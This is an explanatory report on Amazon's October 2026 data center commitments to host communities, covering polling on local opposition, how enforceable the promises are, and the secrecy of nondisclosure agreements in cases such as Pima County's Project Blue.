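# Amazon's October 2026 Data Center Commitment: the $1 billion for host communities, the end of nondisclosure agreements, and how to judge both

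## What Amazon announced and the opposition it was answering

The Amazon Data Center Commitment is Amazon's statement of how it builds and runs its data centers, the buildings full of computers on which websites, banks and artificial intelligence (AI) depend. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), published it on 2 October 2026. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing arm, which rents computing power and storage to companies and governments. Garman's blog post, *The race our nation can't afford to lose* (Garman, 2026), introduced the Commitment together with a spending program called Built Together. Data centers had become an issue in the midterm elections, which were a month away.

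In the Commitment, Amazon promised that its data centers would not raise local electricity bills and that it would publish their energy and water use every year, according to the Taipei Times' *Amazon makes vow to data center towns* (2026). Garman also said that Amazon no longer uses nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with government agencies. NDAs are contracts that bar a party, here often a public official, from revealing specified information.

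Through Built Together, Amazon is committing more than $1 billion over five years to US communities that host its data centers. *Amazon launches new data center commitments* (Capelouto, 2026) lists free community college, training in the trades and energy-efficiency upgrades for homes, all in "data center counties". *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (ABC News, 2026) also lists water projects and other local priorities.

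Garman's post put its warning before its promises. He compared building data centers to building the interstate highways and argued that the countries that lead in AI will shape it. He wrote that more than 100 moratoriums (temporary bans on approving new data centers) were under consideration, and that if they passed the United States "could be writing its own losing ticket to this race". He added that foreign countries were seeding misinformation to slow construction. The Taipei Times reported that researchers who study disinformation think such claims overstate the foreign role in a grassroots movement. Whether Amazon keeps its promises to a county is a separate question from whether the country loses anything when a county rejects a data center.

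### Data centers, and why AI made them so large

A data center holds rows of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. Other equipment supplies the computers with electricity, and backup equipment, usually diesel generators, keeps them running when the grid fails. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which fans and chillers remove. Many designs also cool the building by evaporating water.

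Small data centers have been around for decades and few people noticed them, but AI has led companies to build much larger ones. To train a large model, a company runs one enormous calculation across many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so companies pack them close together, and each draws far more power than an ordinary server processor. Serving the finished model to customers takes additional chips. ABC News reported that some of the resulting buildings dwarf football stadiums and use more energy than small cities. One Amazon project in northern Indiana will add 2.4 gigawatts of capacity by the company's account, more than the output of two typical nuclear reactors.

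People already dispute how much water such a site needs. An expert quoted by ABC News (2025) on Amazon's plans for North Carolina spoke of millions of gallons a day, while Garman said Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000. Part of the gap arises because the first figure describes a very large site and the second an average building.

Companies are also shifting data center construction to rural areas. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports, from a Pew Research Center analysis, that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but most of the planned ones are in rural areas. So the largest industrial projects in the country are going to places whose governments have often never handled anything like them.

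Amazon is among the biggest builders of data centers. Its capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, was $128 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it announced plans to spend $200 billion that year, and in July it raised the figure to $220 billion. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, noted that the total also covers robots and satellites, so it is larger than the data center budget. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, kept the forecast at $220 billion on the 29 October results call. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese-language report on the call, put third-quarter capital spending at $75.9 billion, most of it for AWS and AI, and said management expects a "significant" increase in 2027.

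In the twelve months to the end of September, Amazon's capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion. Jassy defends the spending by saying that customers take the new capacity almost as fast as Amazon can install it, and AWS sales did grow 39.3% in the third quarter, to $46 billion. A local official can conclude that Amazon has a strong commercial reason to want sites approved quickly, whatever one thinks about the race with other countries.

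### How a project reaches a town

A company needs several things from several bodies to build a data center, and no single office approves the whole project. The order varies from place to place, and so does state law, but responsibilities in the United States are usually divided as follows.

| What the project needs | Who usually decides |
| --- | --- |
| Land | The owner, who sells, leases or grants an option to buy. State or county development offices often help find the site. |
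| Zoning | A planning commission holds a hearing and gives advice, then the county board or city council votes. Where the zoning already allows data centers, staff may approve the plan without a vote. |
| Electricity | The utility studies the demand and negotiates terms. A state commission approves the rates of investor-owned utilities, and often special contracts too. City-owned utilities and cooperatives mostly answer to their own boards. |
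| Water | The local water utility, or a state agency if the company draws directly from a river or aquifer. |
| Backup generators | The state or regional air-quality agency, which issues the permit. |
| Tax terms | The legislature, for exemptions from state sales tax. Local governing bodies, for reductions in property tax. |

The arrangements differ widely among Amazon's own projects. In Somervell County, Texas, Amazon plans a campus on land owned by the power company Vistra, next to Vistra's Comanche Peak nuclear plant. The plant will supply electricity over dedicated lines, and the cooling water will come from a salty industrial reservoir under rights that Amazon leases from Vistra. In Indiana, Amazon instead made long-term agreements with two utilities. It must pay one of them, Indiana Michigan Power, for at least 80% of the demand it has projected, even if it uses less.

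Sometimes another company's name is on the application. In northwest Louisiana, a developer, STACK Infrastructure, owns the three campuses that Amazon will use. State governments are often partners in a project rather than neutral judges of it. When Amazon announced a $10 billion investment in Montgomery County, Missouri, the director of the state's Department of Economic Development praised it as a product of "strong collaboration" among local leaders, utilities and educators.

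Residents get their formal say mainly at the zoning hearing and, where local law requires one, at a vote on taxes. By then the company may have spent months arranging land and power. If officials signed an NDA at the start, neighbors may first learn what the project is at the public hearing.

### What residents object to

Electricity bills are a recurring concern. A utility that builds power plants and lines for one huge customer may spread some of the cost over all its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its regulated prices. Erik Nordman, who directs the Institute of Public Utilities at Michigan State University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that utilities are talking about building on the scale of whole cities, and in some cases whole states, to serve one data center. Garman says blaming data centers for rising rates is scapegoating, and attributes the increases mainly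 to an old, underinvested grid.

Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, described data centers' water demand to the same reporters as "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". Garman's rebuttal compares data centers with golf courses and almond farms across the whole country, so it doesn't show whether a particular town's wells and pipes will cope.

Data centers also make noise, from cooling fans that run day and night and from generators during tests and outages. In Somervell County, Amazon describes the generators as a safety feature that runs infrequently, mostly for brief midday tests.

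Tax breaks draw opposition even where they are routine. *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests* (VanderHart, 2026) reported that nearly 75% of Oregon voters oppose tax breaks for data centers and two-thirds support a temporary block on new AI data centers. Secrecy makes each of the other complaints worse, because residents who cannot find out which company is coming, or on what terms, cannot check the reassurances about bills and water.

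Shannon Kellogg, who works on public policy at AWS, argued in July that calls for moratoriums often reflect broader questions about affordability, growth and infrastructure (Lexington Institute, *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript*, 2026). This is probably partly right, but most of the complaints above are about the local effects of data centers, and Amazon concedes this by making promises about bills, water and NDAs.

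### What the polls measured

About 6 in 10 Americans support limiting how many new data centers companies can build. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research and the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute surveyed 3,424 adults in July 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reported majority support for limits regardless of party. Majorities also wanted data centers to pay for grid upgrades and use clean energy. Respondents could favor all of these policies at once.

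Support for limits looks weaker when people have to pick one position. For *Data Center National Polling* (2026), published by the advocacy group ARI, the firm Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters on 17–19 July which view came closest to their own. In that poll, 42% said data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction, and 14% said communities should support it. ARI's headline figure of 71% combines the first two groups, so it includes both people who would accept a data center on conditions and people who would rather not have one.

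Answers also depend on whether the question is about the country or the neighborhood. From 29 May to 1 June, The Economist and the pollster YouGov asked adults whether new data centers are good or bad for the country, on a five-point scale from "very good" to "very bad". The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) reported a net rating of minus 26, and RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* gave the split as 22% good and 48% bad. When asked about a data center in their own community, 60% were opposed and 24% in favor.

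Other pollsters get quite different levels of local opposition:

- Gallup found seven in 10 Americans opposed to an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all respondents strongly opposed, as Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported in May.
- The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* put opposition at 65% among some 3,200 adults. Its question specified that the local data center would support AI.
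- Public First got only 46% against and 26% in favor, in a poll that ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) presented in August. It tested ten kinds of local development, and data centers still came last.

Because the polls vary this much, changes between polls with the same wording deserve more weight than the level in any one poll, and those changes all show opposition rising. Heatmap Pro has asked an identical question four times. In August 2025, 43% of respondents were for and 42% against; by February 2026 opposition was 51%, and in a survey of 2,045 registered voters on 8–13 August it reached three-quarters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49%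 in March to 61% in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens conducted between 16 June and 19 July.

Pew's surveys show the concerns behind the shift. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compared a survey of 10,548 adults in July and August with the January survey of 8,512 in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026). The share who think data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%. The share who think they are mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%, the largest increase among the items compared. Only 24% think they are mostly bad for local jobs.

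Two further polls bear directly on Garman's post. One, which Issues & Insights (2026) published in August, asked people to choose between keeping America's lead in AI and limiting the impact of data centers. Limits won among Democrats (67% to 21%), independents (58% to 26%) and Republicans (53% to 36%). An appeal to the AI race therefore runs against majority opinion, even among Republicans. The other poll came out two weeks after the announcement. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that companies can soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for the electricity costs they cause and to reduce local environmental harm. If both results are right and people believe Amazon's promises, the promises will help the company more than the warning will.

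### Timeline of 2026

- January: Microsoft pledges to cover the full power costs of its data centers and to stop requesting local tax breaks. OpenAI promises that its Stargate data centers will not raise local electricity prices.
- February: Amazon announces its $200 billion spending plan for the year.
- March: Microsoft gives up NDAs with government agencies, the first major technology company to do so. Amazon and six other companies (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI) promise the White House that they will supply the electricity for their new data centers themselves and bear the cost of any grid upgrades, the Taipei Times reported.
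- July: Amazon raises its spending forecast to $220 billion.
- August: Amazon declares its support for reporting water data, two months before it promises annual figures.
- 2 October: Garman publishes the Commitment and launches Built Together.
- 29 October: Jassy keeps the $220 billion forecast. On the same day an Amazon fund in Montgomery County, Missouri, celebrates $150,000 in grants to 16 local organizations, which Amazon describes as part of its broader investment in the state.
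- Around the start of November: Amazon announces "tens of millions of dollars" under Built Together for students at eight Virginia community colleges near its data centers. The money covers what federal and state aid leaves unpaid, including books, exam fees and required equipment. Amazon also says that Built Together will support education and job training in Somervell County, Texas.

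## What the commitment says, promise by promise, and what could enforce it

Amazon divided the Commitment into four parts: protecting communities, jobs and economic benefit, community engagement, and responsible building and operation. Amazon said it was codifying what it already does. Inside the Suits' *Amazon's data centre commitment* (2026), a web page that tracks whether Amazon keeps its word, notes that most of the Commitment's sentences are in the present tense. The exact wording therefore matters more than usual, because the document is partly a description of Amazon and only partly a set of promises.

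### The promises, sorted by subject

The commitment to protect communities is mainly about who pays for electricity. Amazon says the prices it pays for electricity are high enough to cover its energy and any "infrastructure improvements that may be required". Newspapers usually paraphrase this as a promise that Amazon's data centers won't raise local bills, which goes further than what Amazon said. Amazon could pay for every line and substation it needs and households might still pay more, because a very large new buyer can push up the wholesale price of power for everyone.

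On jobs and economic benefit, Amazon promises local hiring, and some of the Built Together money pays for training. Nobody can test the hiring promise without a definition of "local." The term might cover an electrician who moves into the county for nine months of construction, or someone who commutes from two counties away.

On community engagement, Amazon says that it works with residents and local organizations and no longer uses NDAs with government agencies. By saying "no longer," Amazon concedes that it used to. Leaders in Richmond County, North Carolina, told WSOC TV that they had signed such agreements before Amazon's project there became public in June 2025 (*Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies*, 2026).

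On responsible building and operation, Amazon promises sound limits at its site boundaries and cooling with non-potable water (water unfit for drinking, such as treated wastewater) "where possible". Backup generators at new sites will meet Tier 4, the strictest federal emissions standard for diesel engines of this kind. Amazon will also publish its energy use, water use and share of carbon-free power every year.

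"Where possible" is a large exception. For example, treated wastewater might be available three miles away but require a new pipe, and Amazon has not said who decides whether that counts as possible.

The sound promise has a subtler gap when data centers are close together. At an Amazon information session for Sidney, Ohio, in September, transcribed in Red Tape Recordings' *Amazon Data Center Community Information Session Webinar 9 3 26* (2026), residents heard that two equally loud data centers do not sound twice as loud as one. This is correct, because two equal sources add up to about 3 decibels more than one, and most people need about 10 decibels more to hear a doubling. But if two neighboring sites each run exactly at the limit, their combined sound at a house between them can exceed it while both operators comply. A county that expects several data centers should set its limit for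 the combined sound.

### Four questions to ask of each promise

A resident can ask four questions about each promise: whether it is new, whether it has a number, whether it has a deadline, and whether an outsider can check it using a document or an instrument that Amazon doesn't control. If Amazon was already doing what it promised, the announcement changes nothing. Without a number, nobody can show that Amazon fell short, and without a deadline, nobody can show that it is late.

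| Promise | New? | Number? | Date? | Can an outsider check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's prices cover its energy and the grid work it needs | No, Amazon said so in March and June | No | No, it describes the present | Partly, in utility filings with the state commission |
| Local hiring | Not much, since training programs came earlier | None reported | None reported | Only if Amazon and its contractors report where workers live |
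| More than $1 billion through Built Together | The total is new | Yes | October 2031 | Partly, through the colleges and groups that receive money |
| Working with residents and local groups | No | No | No | Hardly |
| No NDAs with government agencies | Yes, for Amazon | In effect, zero | 2 October 2026 | Yes, with a public records request |
| Sound limits at site boundaries | Not where a local limit already applies | None reported | None reported | Yes, with a sound meter |
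| Non-potable water "where possible" | No | No | No | Partly, from the water utility |
| Tier 4 generators | Unclear | Yes, federal rules set the emission limits | From October 2026, at new sites | Yes, in each air permit |
| Annual energy, water and carbon-free figures | Partly | No target | First set by October 2027 | Anyone can see whether they appear; verifying them is harder |

The promises on NDAs and generators are the strongest, but both are fairly narrow. The promises on bills and water, which residents complain about most, are old and contain no numbers.

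Whether a promise is new probably matters less than the other three questions. A county still benefits when Amazon puts an old practice in writing, provided someone outside the company can check it. Inside the Suits lists the documents to watch. A utility's filing shows who pays for new lines, an air permit states the generators' tier, and a single county NDA dated after 2 October would show that Amazon had broken its promise to end them.

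### How much of it Amazon had said before

Amazon had made the electricity promise at least twice before October. When it signed the White House pledge in March, it said it was already "paying our full costs without passing them on to others". The same month, Amazon (2026) published an interview in which Brandon Oyer, who leads energy and water strategy at AWS, said the company works with regulators to make sure it pays for transmission lines. Oyer also told a colleague, Petion, in *Inside Amazon's approach to data center sustainability*, that the company prefers recycled water to drinking water wherever possible. The October commitment uses nearly the same wording.

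Other parts of the commitment are older. AWS's *Amazon and Community Outreach*, online by March 2025, describes the company as "listening, learning, and collaborating" to be a good neighbor. Before October, Amazon was already running pre-apprenticeships and fiber-optic splicing workshops for people near its data centers. Some water data was also public. AWS (2026) reported withdrawing 996 million liters in Northern Virginia in 2025.

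Amazon is often more specific about individual counties than it was in its national commitment. In a brochure for Adams County, Ohio, Amazon (2026) told residents that outside air would cool its data centers for about 97% of the year, with water needed only in the hottest periods. In Loudoun County, Virginia, AWS says 19 of its 22 operating sites use reclaimed water. A local official could write numbers like these into an agreement, unlike the phrase "where possible."

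The closest forerunner of the Commitment is a letter Amazon sent to the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, in June 2026. On 10 June, Abbott told the state's utility commission (PUC) and the operator of most of its grid (ERCOT) to make data centers fully fund the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). In its own summary of the letter, Amazon said it agreed that data centers should pay for their energy infrastructure, and described its water efficiency, grid investment and worker training. It also supported reporting water data, including how much water comes from non-potable sources and the share of operating hours when a site needs cooling water. These points cover most of what Amazon announced nationally in October, apart from NDAs, sound and generators.

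Texas then went further than an exchange of letters when Abbott ordered an audit on 3 August of every data center waiting to connect to the grid. Under the order, regulators will refuse to connect any project that fails (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Within two weeks, Abbott's office announced in a press release that Amazon and two other companies would meet the state's standards (Waco Tribune-Herald, *Abbott announces data center standards compliance*, 2026).

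Some Texans doubted this meant much. The Texas Tribune counted at least 43 companies that publicly supported the audit before anyone knew what auditors would ask. Jim Henson of the Texas Politics Project called it "performative on everybody's part". Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, argued that if companies cheer for a rule, it was written for them. These critics may well be right about the politics, but a Texas official can refuse to switch a data center on, and nobody has that power under the October Commitment.

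### How Microsoft's January plan compares

Microsoft made many of the same promises nine months before Amazon, in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). It pledged to cover its own electricity costs, replenish more water than it uses, create local jobs, add to the local tax base, and invest in AI training and nonprofits. Microsoft was more specific than Amazon in several places.

Microsoft said it would ask utilities and state commissions to set its electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It also promised to improve its water use per unit of computing capacity by 40% by 2030 and to publish water data for each of its US data center regions. It said it would replenish water in the same districts where it draws it, which helps a town with a falling water table more than returning water to a wetland in another state.

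The biggest difference is that Microsoft said it won't ask local governments to reduce their property tax rates for its data centers, and Amazon has announced no equivalent. A county can check whether Microsoft is keeping that promise from a single application. Amazon gave a dollar total for its community spending, which Microsoft did not do for its initiative. Amazon also promised cleaner generators, which are not among Microsoft's five commitments.

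Microsoft limited its promises to data centers that it builds, owns and operates. Big technology companies also lease buildings from developers, as Amazon will in northwest Louisiana. Officials there should ask whether the Commitment binds the developer that owns the campuses.

Neither plan included a means of enforcement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how Microsoft would achieve its goals. GeekWire later reported that Microsoft had played a key role in defeating a bill in its home state of Washington that would have required transparency about data centers. A company can sincerely intend to publish its water use and still prefer not to be legally required to, because it can change the terms of a voluntary promise.

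### Who could sue Amazon for breaking its word

No general US law requires a company to do what it has announced. Anyone who wanted to make Amazon keep its commitment would need a more specific legal claim, and the available ones fit this case poorly.

Contract law protects bargains, in which each side gives the other something. Residents of a host county gave Amazon nothing in return for the Commitment, so they have no contract. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result, a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Ypsilanti Township in Michigan tried this argument against General Motors. The township had granted the company tax abatements (tax reductions meant to attract or keep a project) for its Willow Run plant, but the company decided to move the plant's production to Texas. A trial judge ordered General Motors to stay. The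 Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order in 1993, reasoning that any company seeking a tax break talks optimistically about jobs, and that such talk is not a promise.

The Commitment is more definite than that in places, especially about NDAs. Still, a county should be careful about what it signs afterward, because many contracts include a clause in which both sides agree that only the written terms count. A county that signs such a contract in March has probably given up every promise Amazon made in October that the contract leaves out.

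Consumer-protection law can cover a company's public statements about its own conduct. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers, and many states also let consumers sue. In 2002 the California Supreme Court let an activist, Marc Kasky, sue Nike over its public defense of working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and Nike settled the following year. California voters narrowed the law in 2004, so that a private person can sue only after losing money or property.

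This law is hard to apply to a data center for two reasons. First, it protects people as buyers, but someone who lives beside a substation is complaining as a neighbor. Second, a broken promise is not automatically deceptive. The enforcer generally has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or that it stated something false about the present. Amazon wrote its commitment on NDAs in the present tense, which could leave it much more exposed than a promise to try to use fewer. If an agency produced an Amazon NDA signed in 2027 while Amazon's website still said the company used none, an attorney general could point to a false statement of fact.

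Under securities law, which protects investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission or shareholders who lost money can sue over a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor. In the usual fraud case, they must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Built Together comes to about $200 million a year, and Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, so a shortfall would hardly move the share price. Congress has also shielded many predictions from private lawsuits if the company attaches suitable warnings, and Amazon's 2025 sustainability report includes a page of disclaimers about forward-looking statements.

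Shareholders can also apply pressure through resolutions. In *Amazon.com Inc* (2025), the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow asks the company to disclose its climate strategy for data centers. Votes on such resolutions are usually advisory, so even a majority would not compel Amazon to act.

Congress came close to making one of the promises law. The Ratepayer Protection Act would have set a federal standard under which utilities recover the full cost of grid upgrades from the large data centers that need them. The House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September. On 30 September, two days before Garman's post, it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed in the Senate. Inside the Suits found no record of Amazon's position on the bill.

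For now, the main penalty for breaking the Commitment is that other counties where Amazon wants to build will hear about it. That matters to a company that needs so many approvals, but it gives much less protection to a county where Amazon has already finished building.

### How a county can turn a promise into a duty

A promise becomes enforceable when it is written into a document that binds Amazon, and someone else has the power to act if Amazon breaks it. Several kinds of document can do this, but a county controls only some of them.

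Permits are the most familiar means of enforcement. Virginia's environmental regulator allowed Amazon to install and run 201 generators at a data center in Spotsylvania County. Virginia DEQ (2026), a consent order, or legally binding settlement with the company, addressed events at the site on 31 May 2025, while Amazon was still commissioning it. The permit already imposed duties, so the agency did not need to argue about what Amazon had promised. A permit can also turn a company's own offer into a duty. Amazon Data Services' *Permit to Construct Application*, for a site in Frederick County, Maryland, proposed a cap on combined emissions from all the site's emergency generators. If the state writes that cap into the permit, exceeding it is a violation.

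Electricity terms can bind in much the same way. Inside the Suits traced Amazon's 80% payment guarantee in Indiana to Indiana Michigan Power's large-load tariff, the state-approved terms for very big customers. The tariff applies to anyone taking 70 megawatts or more at one site, so Indiana's ratepayers do not depend on Amazon's goodwill for this guarantee. Each month the customer pays for at least 80% of its contracted capacity or of its highest demand in the past 11 months, whichever is greater. It must also sign a contract for at least 12 years and pay an exit fee if it cuts its capacity by more than a fifth.

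A county itself can usually offer zoning approval, and it can ask for a development agreement in exchange. This is a contract between the local government and the developer that sets what the developer may build and what it owes. It can specify a maximum rate of water delivery, a date for road repairs, and what happens if the developer defaults. Because the agreement is a contract, the county can sue to enforce it.

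In a community benefits agreement, the developer instead contracts with local groups, such as unions, churches or neighborhood associations, and sometimes with the local government as well. The groups typically agree to support the project, or at least not to fight it, in return for stated benefits. Those who sign can go to court to enforce the agreement, but other residents generally can't unless it gives them that right, so it matters which groups sign. The groups also need money and staff to monitor a large company for ten or twenty years.

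A county that grants a tax abatement can use a clawback clause to make the company repay it on default. Suppose a county forgoes $10 million in return for 100 permanent jobs, and the company creates 60. A proportional clause would return $4 million to the county. The clause has to define a job and require the company to report the count each year, or the county won't know whether it is owed anything.

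The US Supreme Court has held that when a government demands land or money as a condition of a building permit, the demand must relate to the project's effects and be roughly proportional to them. A sound wall would easily meet that test, but free community college probably wouldn't, so a county that wants Built Together money as a firm obligation needs Amazon to agree to it in a contract. Some counties have little to bargain with. The Texas Tribune found that more than half of the data centers planned in Texas would stand on land that only a county governs, and Texas counties typically have little power to block development. Wherever the project is, the county's leverage is greatest before the vote.

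### One set of commitments, clause by clause

In the spring of 2026, the data center developer DC BLOX offered Indianapolis written commitments that show what a promise looks like once it has been rewritten for enforcement. At least two drafts exist. The 27 April draft deals mainly with noise and generators (DC BLOX, 2026), and the 21 May draft adds detailed terms on screening and spills (DC BLOX, 2026).

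1. *Sound limit.* Noise at the property line may not exceed 65 decibels "measured Lmax", which means the loudest moment counts. An average over an hour would let the developer offset a loud generator test with a quiet forty minutes.
2. *Study before construction.* A qualified acoustical engineer must show that the design meets the limit, and the city gets the study before it issues the permit to build. If the study is missing, the city can simply withhold the permit.
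3. *Yearly test.* The developer must test the sound at least once a year during operation and send the results to the city's administrator and to the district's elected councilor. The councilor has voters to answer to, which makes it less likely that the results end up in a drawer.
4. *Generators.* They must stand in insulated enclosures and run only for tests and power outages, with no tests between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. A neighbor with a clock can check this.
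5. *Weekends and holidays.* The developer will avoid tests on these days "to the extent possible". This is the weakest clause, and it has the same defect as Amazon's promise about water.
6. *Screening.* Walls or fences at least 10 feet high and completely opaque must hide the utility yards on stated sides of stated buildings.
7. *Spills.* A plan to prevent and contain spills must be in effect before the city releases building permits. Sites with many diesel generators store a lot of fuel.

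Nearly every clause has a number or a deadline, and several require the developer to act before it gets something it wants. The first four clauses cover the same subject as Amazon's promise about noise. A county could write that promise as clauses like these without asking Amazon to do more than it says it already does.

Indiana law lets a landowner make written commitments of this kind as part of a rezoning. Once recorded, they bind later owners of the land. The local plan commission can enforce them in court, and so can neighbors if the document designates them. An official who borrows these clauses should also specify who pays for an independent test when residents dispute the developer's own, and how much the developer owes for each day the reading stays above 65.

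## How nondisclosure agreements kept data center plans secret

A county has the most leverage before it votes, but it can use that leverage only if the people voting know who the buyer is and what it wants. Nondisclosure agreements often kept them from knowing. *Can Local Governments Approve Nondisclosure Agreements?* (Cuccaro and Mulligan, 2026), a guide for North Carolina officials, says that companies propose these agreements, rather than local governments. Officials sign because the company refuses to keep talking without one.

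Public-records laws in several states let a government withhold documents about a company that is still choosing a site. An NDA also covers conversations. Records laws don't stop a council member from telling a neighbor what was said in a closed meeting, but the threat of a lawsuit under an NDA might. An NDA can also require secrecy that the law only permits. North Carolina allows but doesn't require a county to withhold records about a company's search for a site, and a county that signs an NDA has promised the company to stay quiet. The county still can't promise to hide records that state law makes public, which the legislature made explicit in 2023.

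### From the first approach to the announcement

Amazon's own emails show how a search for a data center site can begin. The Sugarloaf Alliance, a preservation group in Frederick County, Maryland, obtained them through records requests and a court case. Pat Garofalo, who campaigns against corporate subsidies, quoted them in Boondoggle's *Amazon's Secret Data Center Dealings*, alongside commentary hostile to Amazon.

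In the summer of 2019, AWS wanted Maryland's commerce department to send counties a "blind" request for proposals, so that they would offer sites without knowing Amazon was asking. AWS typically asked counties to sign NDAs later, when it had narrowed its list and was ready to visit. One AWS manager asked whether a county would sign "our stock NDA", since there was no time to negotiate one, and a state official assured him that it would. The manager also wanted landowners not to be involved at that stage.

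Landowners are sometimes asked to sign NDAs too. Kainz (2025) reported for NBC News, in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, that three men offered Timothy Grosser $10 million for his 250-acre farm in Mason County, Kentucky. One said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" but wouldn't give its name or his own. He asked Grosser to sign an NDA in exchange for limited information about the project, and Grosser refused. Five months later, local officials revealed at a public meeting that the project was a data center.

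The project gets a code name for officials to use in emails and on agendas. Louisiana has had a "Project Gondor" and a "Project Fast and Furious". An intermediary often stands in for the eventual user. It may be a real developer or a shell company that exists mainly to hold land or sign papers for someone else. Code names and shell companies can hide information that an NDA can't. If a county board has to approve the NDA in open session, anyone can read it, but Cuccaro and Mulligan note that the company can sign through a little-known subsidiary.

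Some companies want each official to sign the nondisclosure agreement, which warns officials that the company may seek damages from them personally. Others want a single signature on behalf of the whole government. Companies worry particularly about elected officials, because no one can fire them for talking.

Once officials have signed a nondisclosure agreement, they can negotiate over land, water, power and taxes in private. Open-meetings laws often permit this for business recruitment, though in North Carolina the vote on an economic development contract must be public. Residents may learn the buyer's name from an official announcement, a leak or a records request, but a request doesn't always reveal it. WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026) described a Georgia water authority's development agreement in which even the company's name was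 blacked out.

### Project Blue in Pima County, Arizona

Project Blue was a plan for up to ten data centers on 290 acres of county land southeast of Tucson. Pima County signed an NDA with AWS about the project on 1 March 2023 (Novaknown, *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret*, 2026). The procurement director signed for the county. A county spokesman told Arizona Luminaria (2025), a local news site, that the elected Board of Supervisors had delegated the power to sign to the procurement office.

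The agreement defined confidential information broadly. The definition, quoted by the Arizona Daily Star, included the "nature, content and existence" of the parties' discussions, so an official who confirmed that the county was talking to Amazon would have broken the agreement. Information didn't have to be marked confidential if a person reasonably should have considered it so. Officials had to guess what met that standard, and it was always safer to say nothing.

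The text referred to Amazon only as an "undisclosed counterparty", although a heading at the top of the document named the company. According to Arizona Luminaria, the county also agreed not to tell its own personnel who the final user was unless the law required it.

The agreement required secrecy for five years, the longest term county policy allowed, or until the project was complete, whichever came first. The county expected the first building to open as early as 2027 and the whole campus to be finished in 2029. On that schedule, the agreement could have kept Amazon's name secret until March 2028, by which time the first data center might already have been running for months.

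The county could release confidential information if someone requested it and public-records law required its release, but it had to give Amazon ten days' notice first. In that time, Amazon could ask a court for a protective order to block the release.

The county had used such a clause before, for a project that Murphy, in *Pima may be skirting laws with Amazon non-disclosure agreements*, identified as an Amazon warehouse. Murphy reported that when one person asked for records, the county replied that it was notifying the company, which had ten days to produce a court order. That short delay matters less than the fact that the exception helps only people who already suspect there is something to ask for. The county can also still black out whatever it believes the law lets it withhold.

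In June 2024 the county signed a second NDA with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company that represented other financial backers. Matt Heinz, one of the five supervisors, told Kainz he learned that he was under an NDA only when a spokesperson for the developer phoned and accused him of violating it by talking to a newspaper.

On 17 June 2025 Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 to sell the land to a developer, Beale Infrastructure, for $20.8 million. The county's announcement, *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025), said that Beale would not operate the data center and that the operator "will be announced in the future". Rex Scott, who chairs the board and voted for the sale, later told the Arizona Daily Star that the board had never received any communication naming the end user.

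Tucson, which was supposed to annex the site and supply its water, knew little more. Its mayor had met the project's leaders in 2023 without learning that the project was a data center. Nikki Lee, the council member for the area, saw a draft development agreement in May 2025 but couldn't discuss it publicly until July. In the City of Tucson's *Summary of What You Need to Know About Project Blue*, Lee told residents that a city official had signed an NDA before her first briefing and that it limited what she could share.

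In July 2025 the county accidentally revealed that Amazon was behind Project Blue. The county administrator answered a records request from Arizona Luminaria with a 2023 memo that read "Project Blue is Amazon Web Services (AWS)", then said the county should have redacted the name. Three weeks earlier, the treasurer of the regional chamber of commerce had warned the supervisors that the operator would "walk" if anyone named it before the approvals were complete. On 6 August the Tucson council voted unanimously against annexing the project site. Anger over the secrecy contributed to the vote, as did objections to the project's water and energy use.

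AWS responded that it had no commitments or agreements to develop Project Blue, and Beale maintained that no other company was behind it. Both statements could be literally true if AWS had only discussed becoming a tenant. But two county memos from 2023 named AWS as the end user, which supervisors would surely have wanted to know before they sold the land. Scott said that he would have voted the same way, but that all five supervisors wished they'd had more information. The county has since tightened its rules on NDAs.

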